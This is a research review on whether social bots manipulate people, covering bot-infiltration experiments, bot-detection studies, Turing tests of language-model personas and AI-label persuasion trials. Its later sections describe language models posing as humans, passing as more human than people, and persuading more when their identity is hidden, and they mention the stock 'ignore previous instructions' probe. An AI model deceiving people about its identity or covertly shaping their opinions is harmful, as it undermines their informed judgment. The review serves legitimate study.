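# Do social bots succeed in manipulating people? The evidence on bot impact

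## What is a social bot, and what would count as manipulating someone?

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and behaves like an ordinary user. It posts, likes, follows people and sometimes replies to them. Companies use bots for marketing, and people who want to look popular buy them as followers. Bots have been used in politics since at least 2010, when a small network of automated Twitter accounts smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. A year later, bots flooded the hashtags that Russian activists were using to discuss their presidential election. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) recounts both episodes.

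Bots are common. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, ran a bot classifier over about 200 million Twitter users who had posted about seven events, from elections to superhero films. On average it labelled about 20% of them as bots, and 43% around the 2020 US election. These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, and they don't show whether bots affect the people who encounter them, which is harder to determine.

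### Who or what runs the account

Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Ng and Carley collected 18 from academic papers published between 2016 and 2024. All of them mention automation, but some also require the account to imitate a human and some require it to be malicious. Ng and Carley drop both requirements and count any automated account that handles content or makes and breaks connections. Their definition works for a census of bots but is too broad for a question about manipulation, because it includes accounts like @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information under a name that identified it as a bot. Openly labelled bots may still influence people, but they don't do so by posing as human. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep? (2017)* sorts automated accounts by their intent and by how closely they imitate people, and reserves the term "social bot" for those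 that imitate people closely, including helpful ones.

A troll account, unlike a social bot, is run by a person who is paid or organised to write posts under a false identity. The best-known examples belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government, whose staff posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. Journalists often called these accounts "Russian bots". Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* that posting by the agency's accounts fell 35% on Russian public holidays. Some of the agency's activity was automated, but the drop on holidays suggests that it relied on human staff.

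Gorwa and Guilbeault found the same mislabelling in research. In a 2017 online experiment by Munger, for instance, the experimenter operated the so-called bots by hand. Much of the best-known evidence on "bots" is therefore about people with fake profiles, and it does not necessarily apply to automated accounts. A person can read and answer an angry reply, which most older bots could not do. People also have to be paid, which limits the number of accounts. If skilled trolls fail to change opinions, cruder software posting the same messages will probably fail too, unless its greater volume makes up the difference.

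Partly automated accounts, or cyborgs, fall between bots and human-run accounts, but there is no agreed boundary. *Bots, elections, and social media (2019)* defines a bot as an account "predominantly controlled by software", while *Social Bots (2017)* also counts accounts that people partly control. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who schedules a week of posts is a cyborg, but they don't answer the question.

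In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe a different hybrid they call cyborg propaganda. A campaign app sends each supporter an AI-written caption in their own style, and the supporter posts it. The accounts belong to real people, so they are not social bots, but the posts give the false impression that thousands of people had the same thought independently.

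Older bots were "repetitive, brittle, and poor at conversation", according to *IO Factory (2026)*, a simulation study of influence campaigns. Language-model bots, which use a large language model to write their posts and replies, have much less trouble with this. An early example was "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted with ChatGPT (analysed by Yang and Menczer, cited in *AgentRob (2026)*). An AI agent is a language-model system that can also plan and carry out many steps, such as running several accounts and choosing whom to answer, with little human direction. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat of an AI swarm, which would be made up of many such agents with lasting identities and a common goal. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, see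 no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Most political argument online is a legitimate attempt to influence people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* uses awareness, the usual criterion, to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion gives them honest arguments and leaves them with beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* instead defines manipulation as persuasion that compromises a person's ability to reason and decide. Deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

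*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that manipulation may not need to be hidden, as when someone is guilt-tripped into donating to charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt, charm and exaggeration among a manipulator's tactics, and a target may notice any of them.

Manipulation is somewhat easier to identify with social bots, because they usually mislead people about something specific. A bot may mislead people about its identity, as when a program poses as a friendly nurse from Ohio. Bots may also mislead people about the size of a crowd, as when one operator uses 300 accounts that look like 300 residents, which is called astroturfing. Or the content they post may be false. A campaign need not use all of these. A bot can post accurate unemployment figures while disguised as a person, or repeat a lie while openly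 labelled as a bot.

Most studies measure influence by comparing people who saw a message with people who did not, which does not isolate the effect of deception. To measure manipulation, a researcher would have to keep the message the same and vary the deception, for example by posting the same text from a labelled bot and from a disguised one, or from one account and from fifty. Influence studies can still show that a campaign changed nobody's mind, and so did not succeed in manipulating minds, whatever its operators intended. If the campaign did change minds, they cannot show that deception was the reason, because it may have had a decent argument that would have worked just as well under a real name.

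### Levels of success

Whether a bot campaign worked depends on which effect is measured. In an invented example, a landlords' group pays an operator to run 300 bots against a rent cap before a city referendum.

| Level | What it means | The rent-cap campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance as a contact (infiltration) | Real users follow, befriend or answer the bots | 12,000 residents follow at least one bot |
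| Exposure | The posts appear in people's feeds | 90,000 residents |
| Engagement | People like, share or reply | 5,000 residents, nearly all of them already against the cap |
| Mood or opinion | People feel or think differently than they would have without the campaign | No change |
| Behaviour | People vote, pay or protest differently | No change |
| Collective outcome | An election, a market or a public debate turns out differently | The cap passes, as it would have anyway |

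The operator can truthfully tell the client that the campaign reached 90,000 people and engaged 5,000. The landlords have got nothing for their money.

Real bots can also succeed at one level and fail at the next. Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, launched a language-model bot, openly named CommentRobot, that comments on users' posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov analysed more than 106,000 posts from January 2024. Posts that received a bot comment drew 23% more comments and 11% more likes, often because people began talking to each other below the post. But the users who received bot comments did not go on to post more, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary from the association that publishes the study's journal.

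A campaign can also skip levels. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found that people mostly saw the Russian posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, so the trolls reached them without becoming their contacts. Similarly, a scammer can get someone to send money without changing any of their political opinions.

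The lower levels are easy to count, but the counts are less reliable than they look. Eady and colleagues measured "potential exposure," which means that a post was in a person's timeline, but nobody knows whether the person read it. Engagement totals may include likes and shares from other fake accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault pointed out in 2018 that outside researchers could not tell how much such accounts were inflating these totals, especially on a closed platform like Facebook.

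### Why influence is hard to measure

The last three rows of the rent-cap table show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the bots. No real researcher could know this, because nobody can observe the same city both with and without the campaign. Every study therefore needs a stand-in for the counterfactual.

People who never saw the posts are a poor guide to what the exposed people would have thought without them, because people choose whom they follow. Suppose 70% of the exposed residents oppose the rent cap, against 45% of everyone else. Landlords are more likely than tenants to follow accounts that complain about rent control, so the gap could have existed before the first bot posted. The Russian campaign's audience was skewed in a similar way. Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of its posts in their timelines as Democrats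 or independents had.

Self-selection is one form of confounding, in which a third factor drives both exposure and outcome. News can also be that third factor. Almond and colleagues mention Hillary Clinton's stumble as she left a 9/11 commemoration in September 2016. Russian trolls responded to the story, and some voters presumably did too. A chart of trolling against Clinton's poll numbers could therefore show a clear correlation even if no voter had read a troll post.

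Another problem is that people vote, pay and protest off the platform, so its logs don't record these actions. Somers's *A 4-step plan for fighting social media manipulation in elections* describes a proposal by MIT professors Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles for researchers to catalogue exposure to manipulative messages, link it to voting records, test the messages' effects and then calculate the consequences for vote totals. Linking the data could involve matching phone locations to the home addresses on voter registrations, which would clearly intrude on privacy. Without such links, researchers rely on surveys or whatever the platform records.

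### What each kind of study can show

Study designs differ mainly in how well they estimate what people would have done without the bot. Field experiments are the best design for measuring effects on individuals. The researcher randomly assigns who meets the bot, so with enough people the two groups should be alike in everything else, including traits nobody measured. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) compares the bots in such experiments to actors the psychologist Stanley Milgram had stare up at a building from the pavement, to see whether passers-by would look up too. Researchers can randomise what a bot does, who it appears to be, its whole program or a scene with several bots.

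Field experiments have an ethical drawback, because participants usually do not know they are in one and the bot usually deceives them. Krafft and colleagues observe that even a bot that upvotes random posts gives the false impression that it likes them. They conclude that experiments without consent must clearly pose minimal risk. Field experiments are therefore likely to reveal more about mild interventions than about hostile ones.

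A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes exposure almost at random. The Russian holidays are a good example because Americans do not celebrate them and they have no obvious connection to US politics. Almond and colleagues could therefore compare US election betting odds, an outcome outside Twitter, on days with more and less trolling. The inference fails if the holidays affected the odds in any way other than through the trolls. The study also relies on seven holidays a year, and a one-day lull is a weak test of what years of trolling might have done.

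The next method is the matched comparison, in which researchers compare exposed people with unexposed people who resemble them in age, party and so on. It assumes that no unmeasured difference between the groups matters. Eady and colleagues used a closely related design. They surveyed the same 1,496 Twitter users at several points in the 2016 campaign and tested whether those with more exposure changed more. This accounts for fixed traits, such as lifelong party loyalty, but not for anything else that happened to those people between surveys. Eady and colleagues stress that they cannot confidently call the relationships causal.

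An unadjusted correlation shows only that bots and an outcome occur together. Simulation is the weakest evidence of what bots have done, because its results follow from the modeller's assumptions, but it can show that a mechanism is possible and what conditions it would need to work.

This ranking is less certain for elections and whole societies. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that experiments on individuals cannot settle questions at that level, and they compare the problem to testing a power grid. If an experiment overloads a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the experiment finds no effect. If it overloads enough of them, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group, so treated and untreated substations again look the same. Social media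 users are connected in a similar way, so someone whom an experiment shields from a post may still hear about it from a friend. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to combine experiments with observational data and models. They are right that a null result among individuals leaves room for a collective effect, but anyone who claims such an effect needs separate evidence for it.

Three statistical terms recur in the results. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 42% is two percentage points (and a 5% increase). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would typically move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true value in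 a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

The interval around an estimate often matters more than the estimate. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure to the Russian accounts was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They detected no relationship, because zero is well inside that interval, but so is a shift of half a point in either direction.

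## Do people accept bots as contacts and pay attention to them?

Researchers first tested whether people would accept bots, probably because acceptance is the easiest kind of success to count. Between 2010 and 2015, several groups released bots on Twitter, Facebook and a site for book lovers and recorded who befriended or answered them. Most of these bots did well, but one small set failed badly. The results are now dated because the platforms have changed and the bots of that time mostly reused other people's words.

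### Two tests in 2011

In January 2011 the Web Ecology Project, a research group, began a contest on Twitter. Three teams wrote bots and ran them for two weeks on 500 users who tweeted about cats and did not know about the contest. Each team had one lead bot that could score points and as many support bots as it liked. A team earned one point for each target who followed its lead bot and three points for every reply, mention or retweet. The bots had to run without human help, but the teams could change the code once, after the first week.

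In *When social bots attack*, Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012) analysed the data afterwards and found that 202 targets (40%) had responded to a bot at least once.

| Lead bot | Persona | Support bots | Mutual connections | Replies, mentions and retweets | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @JamesMTitus | Cat enthusiast, 24, from New Zealand | 5 | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| @ninjzz | Shy woman looking for friends | 10 | 99 | 28 | 183 |
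| @sarahbalham | Young woman from the country, new to the city | 0 | 119 | 17 | 170 |

All three bots ended up with about 100 mutual connections, even though @sarahbalham posted only 143 tweets and had no helpers. They differed far more in how many replies they got. @JamesMTitus won by tweeting a lot and addressing people directly. A bot could apparently gain contacts with very little effort but had to be more active to get replies.

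Facebook looked like a harder target, because people used it mainly to keep up with friends and family. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, tested this with 102 bots over eight weeks. The bots first befriended one another, so their profiles would not look friendless, and posted random quotations as status updates. They then sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for female profiles and 15.9% for male ones.

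Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and more than half also accepted. The exact figure is uncertain because Boshmaf and colleagues give 1,921 acceptances (54.6%), but their total of 3,055 for both stages is consistent only with the 2,079 (59%) that The Register (2011) reported. The acceptance rate depended on how many friends the bot and the target had in common, and reached as high as 80%.

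Friendship let the bots read information that users hid from strangers. The bots could see the email addresses of 2.4% of the 3,055 new friends before connecting with them and 71.8% afterward. For birth dates, the share rose from 3.5% to 72.4%. The bots could also see more about the friends of those friends, over a million people who had not accepted a request from a bot. Someone gathering data for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) could use this information without the bots doing anything more.

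Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 bots, and only after users had flagged them as spam. All 20 had female profiles. In a pilot, where the bots had neither befriended each other nor posted updates, it had blocked 14 out of 15. Adding a few fake friends and borrowed quotations seems to have made the later bots much less likely to be blocked.

### A bot with an empty profile

*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a bot that became popular by accident. Its profile was blank, whereas the Facebook bots tried to look like people. The researchers had been using its account, lajello, to collect data from aNobii, a social network for book lovers. In July 2010 the site began showing users who had visited their pages. The bot visited every profile it could reach about twice a month, so people kept finding lajello's name in their guestbooks. Many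 wrote to welcome it or to ask what it wanted.

By December 2011, lajello had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people. Only one account on the site, a well-known writer's, had received messages from more people. The visits clearly caused these messages, because the messages almost stopped when Aiello and colleagues paused the program for several months, then picked up again when they restarted it.

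In November 2011, the researchers tested whether the bot could use its popularity to influence whom people connected with. The bot sent about 3,000 messages, each suggesting that an Italian user connect with another named user. The researchers chose some of the pairs with an algorithm that predicts friendships and the others at random. In the next 36 hours, 361 users made at least one new connection, and 52% of them followed the bot's suggestion.

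Aiello and colleagues call this a 52% success rate, but their denominator leaves out everyone who made no connection at all. About 188 people did what the bot suggested, which is roughly 6% of the suggestions sent. (The site's administrators soon suspended lajello and deleted its messages, so some recipients may never have seen theirs.)

The algorithm also picked pairs who were fairly likely to connect anyway, so the random suggestions are better evidence of influence. These made up 11% of the successes, or about 20 people who connected with a randomly chosen user, apparently because an account with no profile picture and no books suggested it. The effect is real but small, and following the suggestion took only a click.

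### Influence scores and 120 Twitter bots

Researchers began grading Twitter bots with commercial influence scores such as Klout, a popular service that rated users from 1 to 100 using a secret formula that included followers, retweets and mentions. In *You followed my bot! Transforming robots into influential users in Twitter*, Messias, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) built simple bots and measured them with Klout and a similar service, Twitalyzer. One bot reached a Klout score of 37.5 and another 12.3. They had suspected that such scores were easy to manipulate, and they took the result as a sign that the scores measured influence badly.

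*Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) then tested which traits help a bot. Its 120 bots followed people and posted for 30 days. Half only reposted strangers' tweets as their own. The other half also posted sentences from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words usually follow the previous ones in a sample of text. One generated sentence was "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all".

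The 120 bots drew 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, and 1,187 users replied to them, mentioned them, or shared or favourited their posts. Twitter suspended 38 of the bots.

How often a bot was active mattered most for gaining followers. Half the bots became active at random intervals of up to an hour, and the other half at intervals of up to two hours. This difference explained between 49% and 73% of the variation in follower counts, depending on which group the bots targeted. Bots did best when they targeted software developers with no particular ties to each other, and worst when they targeted a close-knit group of developers. The gender of a bot's profile made little difference overall, although the close-knit developers were more likely to follow female profiles.

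The bots that posted scrambled sentences got many more responses than those that only reposted human tweets. Freitas and colleagues suggest that people could not tell the difference because so many real tweets are ungrammatical. But Twitter was also more likely to suspend the bots that posted scrambled sentences, and the comparison leaves out suspended accounts, so part of their lead may be due to the removal of weaker accounts.

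### A failure during the 2015 UK election

Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Bots and Political Influence*, expected bots to make a significant difference to political conversation. They asked 12 volunteers to open new Twitter accounts and tweet about three political broadcasts before the 2015 UK general election. Half of the accounts also ran commercial bot software. Every five minutes, the software tried to follow as many as 100 people using the broadcast's hashtag, and it also retweeted posts with that hashtag.

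Nobody retweeted or mentioned any of the accounts during the broadcasts, and none of them gained more than 12 followers. Of the nine accounts with figures, five had followed other people. Together, those five had followed 309 people and had 26 followers.

Murthy and colleagues attribute their bots' poor results to a lack of social capital, meaning the network an account already has. Software that repeats a message to an account's followers has little effect if the account has hardly any. They think hijacked dormant accounts would have worked better because these already have followers, but no ethics committee would have approved using them. They also acknowledge that theirs was "a very small experiment", and results from half a dozen bots are not enough to show that political bots in general are harmless.

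The successful experiments partly support the explanation. Boshmaf's and Freitas's bots were also new, but they began by befriending or following each other, which gave them an artificial network. Lajello became popular without such a network, so social capital can't fully explain the results. Time and setting probably mattered too. Freitas's bots worked on selected users for a month, whereas Murthy's joined conversations of 24,000 to 52,000 participants for a few broadcasts. Freitas also counted responses to anything a bot posted, while Murthy looked for responses within a particular political discussion, which is closer to what a propagandist would want.

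### Why people accept bots

The simplest reason people accept bots as contacts is reciprocity. On aNobii, more than half of all social links ran in both directions, and people responded to profile visits from the bot lajello with return visits and messages. Many Twitter users also follow back whoever follows them. A bot can use this habit to gain contacts by making the first move thousands of times.

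Freitas's more active bots posted more often but also followed more people, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of posting and following. Since lajello attracted many people for over a year without posting suggestions or anything else of interest, the contact itself may explain most of the effect.

Mutual contacts help as well, though less than the Facebook experiment suggests. The acceptance rate jumped from 19% to well over 50% in the second stage, when the bots approached friends of people who had already accepted a stranger. Those friends may have been unusually open to strangers themselves. The bots also had more friends by then, which made their profiles look more convincing.

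Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, used a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) to isolate the effect of having a mutual contact. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The invisible handshake*, human-looking bots followed ordinary active users, some of whom followed back. The researchers then randomly varied whether those users' own followers had a mutual contact with a bot. A mutual contact made people substantially more likely to connect, but the effect was considerably smaller than earlier observational studies implied. A bot operator can still use this effect, because each person who accepts a bot makes the next acceptance more likely.

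Some users accept almost anyone. In the Web Ecology contest, 87 of the 202 people who responded to the bots did so by the second day. Wagner and colleagues suspect that some had set their accounts to follow back automatically, so they excluded everyone who responded in the first six days and tried to predict which of the remaining users would respond. Their best models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who responded talked with a wider range of people, used Twitter more for conversation than for sharing links, and wrote more about friends and feelings.

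Wagner and colleagues were intrigued that socially active users had not learned to avoid bots. These users may be sociable rather than gullible, because the study defined susceptibility as following or answering a bot, and people who answer everybody will answer bots too. The sample was also small, with 76 susceptible users, all interested in cats, and the models were poor at predicting how much each of them would interact. However, the Facebook results were similar. Among randomly chosen users, those with more friends were more likely to accept a bot.

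### What a follower is worth

Followers are useful to a manipulator only if they are people who read the posts. Freitas and colleagues checked by hand that the 600 users they targeted were human, but the bots had 1,952 followers, so at least 1,352 were from outside that group. Some of these may have been bots, or marketers who follow anyone in the hope of being followed back. The average follower followed 2.6 of the experimental bots, which does not suggest careful selection. More than a fifth of the bots ended the month with over 100 followers, but each had started with up to 39 that were other bots in the experiment.

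The Facebook figures are more trustworthy because Boshmaf and colleagues picked their first targets at random from the whole site, where most profiles presumably belonged to people. About half the acceptances also arrived within a day, which is consistent with how often real users logged in.

Klout scores provide almost no evidence that bots influence people. The highest-scoring of Freitas's bots got 42, while Fabricio Benevenuto, one of the computer scientists who built it, got 27. Yet a program that reposted strangers' tweets probably didn't have more sway over people than he did. Klout rewarded followers and interactions, which the bots gained by being constantly active. A high score was therefore evidence that a bot had been active and that others had reacted to it, but not that it had changed what anyone thought or did.

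People who pay attention to a bot don't necessarily approve of it. About 59% of the messages to lajello were friendly and 16% were hostile, and many users said they felt watched. After the bot sent its suggestions, users set up a group to defend it, with 102 members, and another to complain about it, with 72. This reaction might have suited an operator who wanted to start a quarrel, but it would have been a problem for one who wanted to promote a candidate.

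Freitas and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether bots could influence decisions about products, brands or politicians. More recent evidence also suggests that attracting attention is different from changing behaviour. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) found that symbolic awards on Reddit encouraged users to communicate directly but did not make them more active.

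### Acceptance of language-model bots

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of the participants who could follow a language-model bot did so at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. Partial awareness that the bot was artificial did not seem to deter them. The bot also affected which human participants they followed, since they tended to choose those whose views were close to its accurate ones.

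The gap between this 70% and the 19% of strangers who accepted bots on Facebook in 2011 does not show that bots have become more acceptable, because these participants had joined a study in which choosing whom to follow was part of the task, and the bot was there to provide accurate information. A covert bot on a live platform has to interrupt people who are doing something else, and most of them can ignore it. But it can try again with somebody new with almost no effort, so even a low acceptance rate could give its operator a large audience.

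## Can people tell that an account is a bot, and does knowing protect them?

People can misjudge an account by taking a bot for a person (a miss) or a person for a bot (a false alarm). Someone who calls every account human raises no false alarms but misses every bot, so an accuracy figure means little unless it is broken down by type of error.

### Older bots and political opponents

In September 2020, 113 Americans judged 50 real Twitter profiles, about half of which were probably bots according to two automated detectors. Participants did only modestly better than chance. They were strongly biased towards answering "human", so they mistook bots for humans more often than humans for bots. People who reported more experience with social media did worse, perhaps because users never find out whether their guesses about strangers are right. Participants were also more likely to call a profile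 a bot if its politics differed from their own.

*Misinformation on social media* (Wischnewski, 2022) describes two experiments on this partisan bias. In the first, *Disagree?* (2021), 151 people rated 24 made-up Twitter profiles. They could generally tell the human profiles from the bot-like ones. Overall, disagreeing with a profile's politics did not significantly change whether people called it a bot. The bias appeared only among younger participants who had come across bots before and spent more time on social media. Some of them may not have meant "bot" literally, since Wischnewski notes that the word can also be an insult for someone the speaker disagrees with.

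Other researchers found a more general bias. *Not our kind of crowd!* concludes from two datasets on Americans that partisanship distorts how people picture bots, how well they identify them and whether they would interact with them.

In Wischnewski's second experiment, 223 American Twitter users said whether they would follow, share or answer 18 profiles. Hardly anyone wanted to interact with a profile from the other political side, however human it looked. Among profiles on their own side, people preferred the human-looking ones. Wischnewski thought bots were better suited to repeating a topic until it seemed to be trending. She found the results reassuring because a bot has to both seem human and share the user's opinions to get a response, and very few bots did both, she said in a statement from the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021). That was reasonable in 2021, but an operator can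 now get both qualities by giving a language model a paragraph of instructions.

Political suspicion protects people from some bots, but it also leads them to dismiss real opponents. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of bot accusations on Twitter, calls for research into how dismissing human opinions as "bot chatter" affects public debate.

### Language-model bots

The first figures on how accurately people identify language-model bots come from tests of models that are now several generations old. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put people and bots together on a private server running Mastodon, a Twitter-like network. Each of the 30 bots paired one of ten personas with one of three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2). The 36 human participants discussed world politics with the bots in three four-day rounds. After each round, the people said which accounts they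 thought were bots, and they were right 42% of the time.

In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the persona affected the results much more than the model did. Two of the personas that people detected least were politically outspoken women with a talent for organisation and strategy.

The researchers also gave the human participants personas to play, written in the same way as the bots' prompts. This probably made the humans harder to recognise.

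Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, then showed posts from that experiment to 1,095 people who could read them but not reply. Each person saw two threads of five responses each and clicked on the ones they thought came from bots. Accuracy was again 42%, and only two people got all ten right. The reported rate of misses (bots taken for humans) was 49%. If this is a share of all answers, false alarms (humans taken for bots) made up only about 9%.

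A coin toss is the wrong baseline for the participants' 42% accuracy, because bots had written 85% of the responses in the original dataset. If the survey had a similar mix, anyone who marked every post as a bot's would have scored about 85%. The participants' main mistake was therefore to assume that most of the posts came from people, and their score is little evidence about whether they could tell a bot's post from a person's.

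People did somewhat better with whole conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), they failed to pick out the real Reddit discussion in 39% of cases. Many said that the generated discussions were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing. An operator could presumably fix some of this by instructing the bots to be less polite.

A Turing test is harder for the machine because a judge can question it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with students and online workers. In each game, the judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side before saying which was the person.

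| Program | How often judges chose it over the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The judges usually recognised the chatbot ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing.

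Most judges made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly. Saying something bizarre or telling the other party to ignore its previous instructions worked best. Knowing more about language models did not consistently help judges.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study, predicted that its judges would beat chance because Finnish language and culture should be harder to imitate. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16, and three judges could not decide. With so few games, the judges could still be somewhat better than chance, but they were clearly not good at telling bots from people.

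Judges in a Turing test know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine. People scrolling through replies get no such warning and seldom interrogate anyone. A social media account offers other clues, such as its age, its contacts and when it posts. But few people check these before reading a comment, and most probably can't recognise a well-instructed language-model bot from its text alone.

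### How looking for bots changes people's view of others

Bots may also affect people who don't believe what the bots post. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this in two experiments with 964 online workers, reported in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*. Each participant visited 20 Twitter profiles, half bot-like and half real, and labelled each one as human or bot without being told whether they were right. They answered the same questions about bots before and after the task.

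In the first experiment, with 308 people, one group saw clear-cut profiles and another saw a set in which half were ambiguous. Only some of the profiles were political. In the second experiment, all 656 people saw the same political profiles, half of which were ambiguous. The figures on regulation come only from the second experiment.

| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
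| Own ability to recognise bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on the average user (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Participants who wanted the strictest restrictions | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how common bots are. They compare participants' first estimate, 31.9%, with Twitter's figure of 5%, Elon Musk's 20% and a 2017 academic estimate of 9% to 15%. The participants' estimate looks high, but the true figure is unknown, and Ng and Carley put it at 43% for the 2020 US election.

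The participants also thought that bots influenced other people much more than themselves. Psychologists call this third-person perception, and it is common with media messages that people consider harmful. Some participants may have been right, since they were online workers, who tend to know the internet well. But they had little reason to trust their own judgment. Their confidence before the task explained only about 1% of the variation in how accurately they recognised bots, and those whose confidence rose most during the task tended to do slightly worse.

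Support for stricter rules grew most among people who lost confidence in their ability to spot bots and among those who came to see others as more easily influenced. These links were weak, and together with age, education and party they explained about 3% of the change. A rise in the estimated number of bots did not predict the change. When participants ranked possible countermeasures, 25.8% put laws aimed at platforms first, 22.8% chose penalties for bot operators, 14.5% preferred to accept bot manipulation as normal, and 7.1% chose media literacy campaigns.

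The experiments had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing any bots, so Yan and colleagues can't rule out that repetition changed some answers. The gap between self and others also widened very little. A more basic problem is that the researchers asked people to look for bots in a set where half the profiles were bots, which might lead anyone to raise their estimate. A user who doesn't notice a bot would have no reason to react the same way, so the result probably has as much to do with being alert to bots as with encountering them. Warnings and news stories could have a similar effect.

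Still, no bot had to make a convincing argument to cause this change in opinion. Suppose a resident in the rent-cap example learns that 300 accounts opposing the cap are fake. The resident still supports the cap, but may now suspect that genuine opponents are bots too, think the neighbours are easily fooled, and want the city to police online comments. That would be a success for an operator who wanted people to distrust each other, but not for one who only wanted to defeat the cap.

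### Does an AI label make a message less persuasive?

Failing to spot a bot matters less if it influences people just as much when they know what it is. Several experiments have tested whether knowing makes a difference by keeping the message the same and changing only what people believe about its source.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each saw a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message carried a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this effect by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence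 interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label.

Nearly everyone believed the labels, so disbelief cannot explain the result. However, the interval is consistent with a reduction of almost three points, close to a third of the whole effect. Older participants also reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

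In conversations, too, labelling the speaker as an AI seemed not to make it less persuasive. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, whether the researchers had introduced the speaker as an AI or as an "expert". However, only 45% of the expert group later wrote about the speaker in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The label still made no detectable difference when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

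Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used much the same method and got a different result. Their 554 participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. People who knew they were debating an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory, while those who thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13. The same model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought their opponent was human also saw it as more neutral, which may be why their confidence fell further.

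The deception was elaborate, with backstories, delays, spelling mistakes and sessions only during office hours, but 87 people still doubted that they were talking to a human. The researchers removed them from the analysis, which could have left a more trusting group among those told they were talking to a human. By a rough calculation, if those 87 had stayed in and reacted like the people who knew it was an AI, the gap would have been about four points instead of six. That is still sizeable, so hiding a bot's identity probably helps it on some subjects. Ballot and colleagues suspect that health is one of them because it matters to people personally, and that people have also become warier of chatbots.

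### Trusting a source less without resisting it

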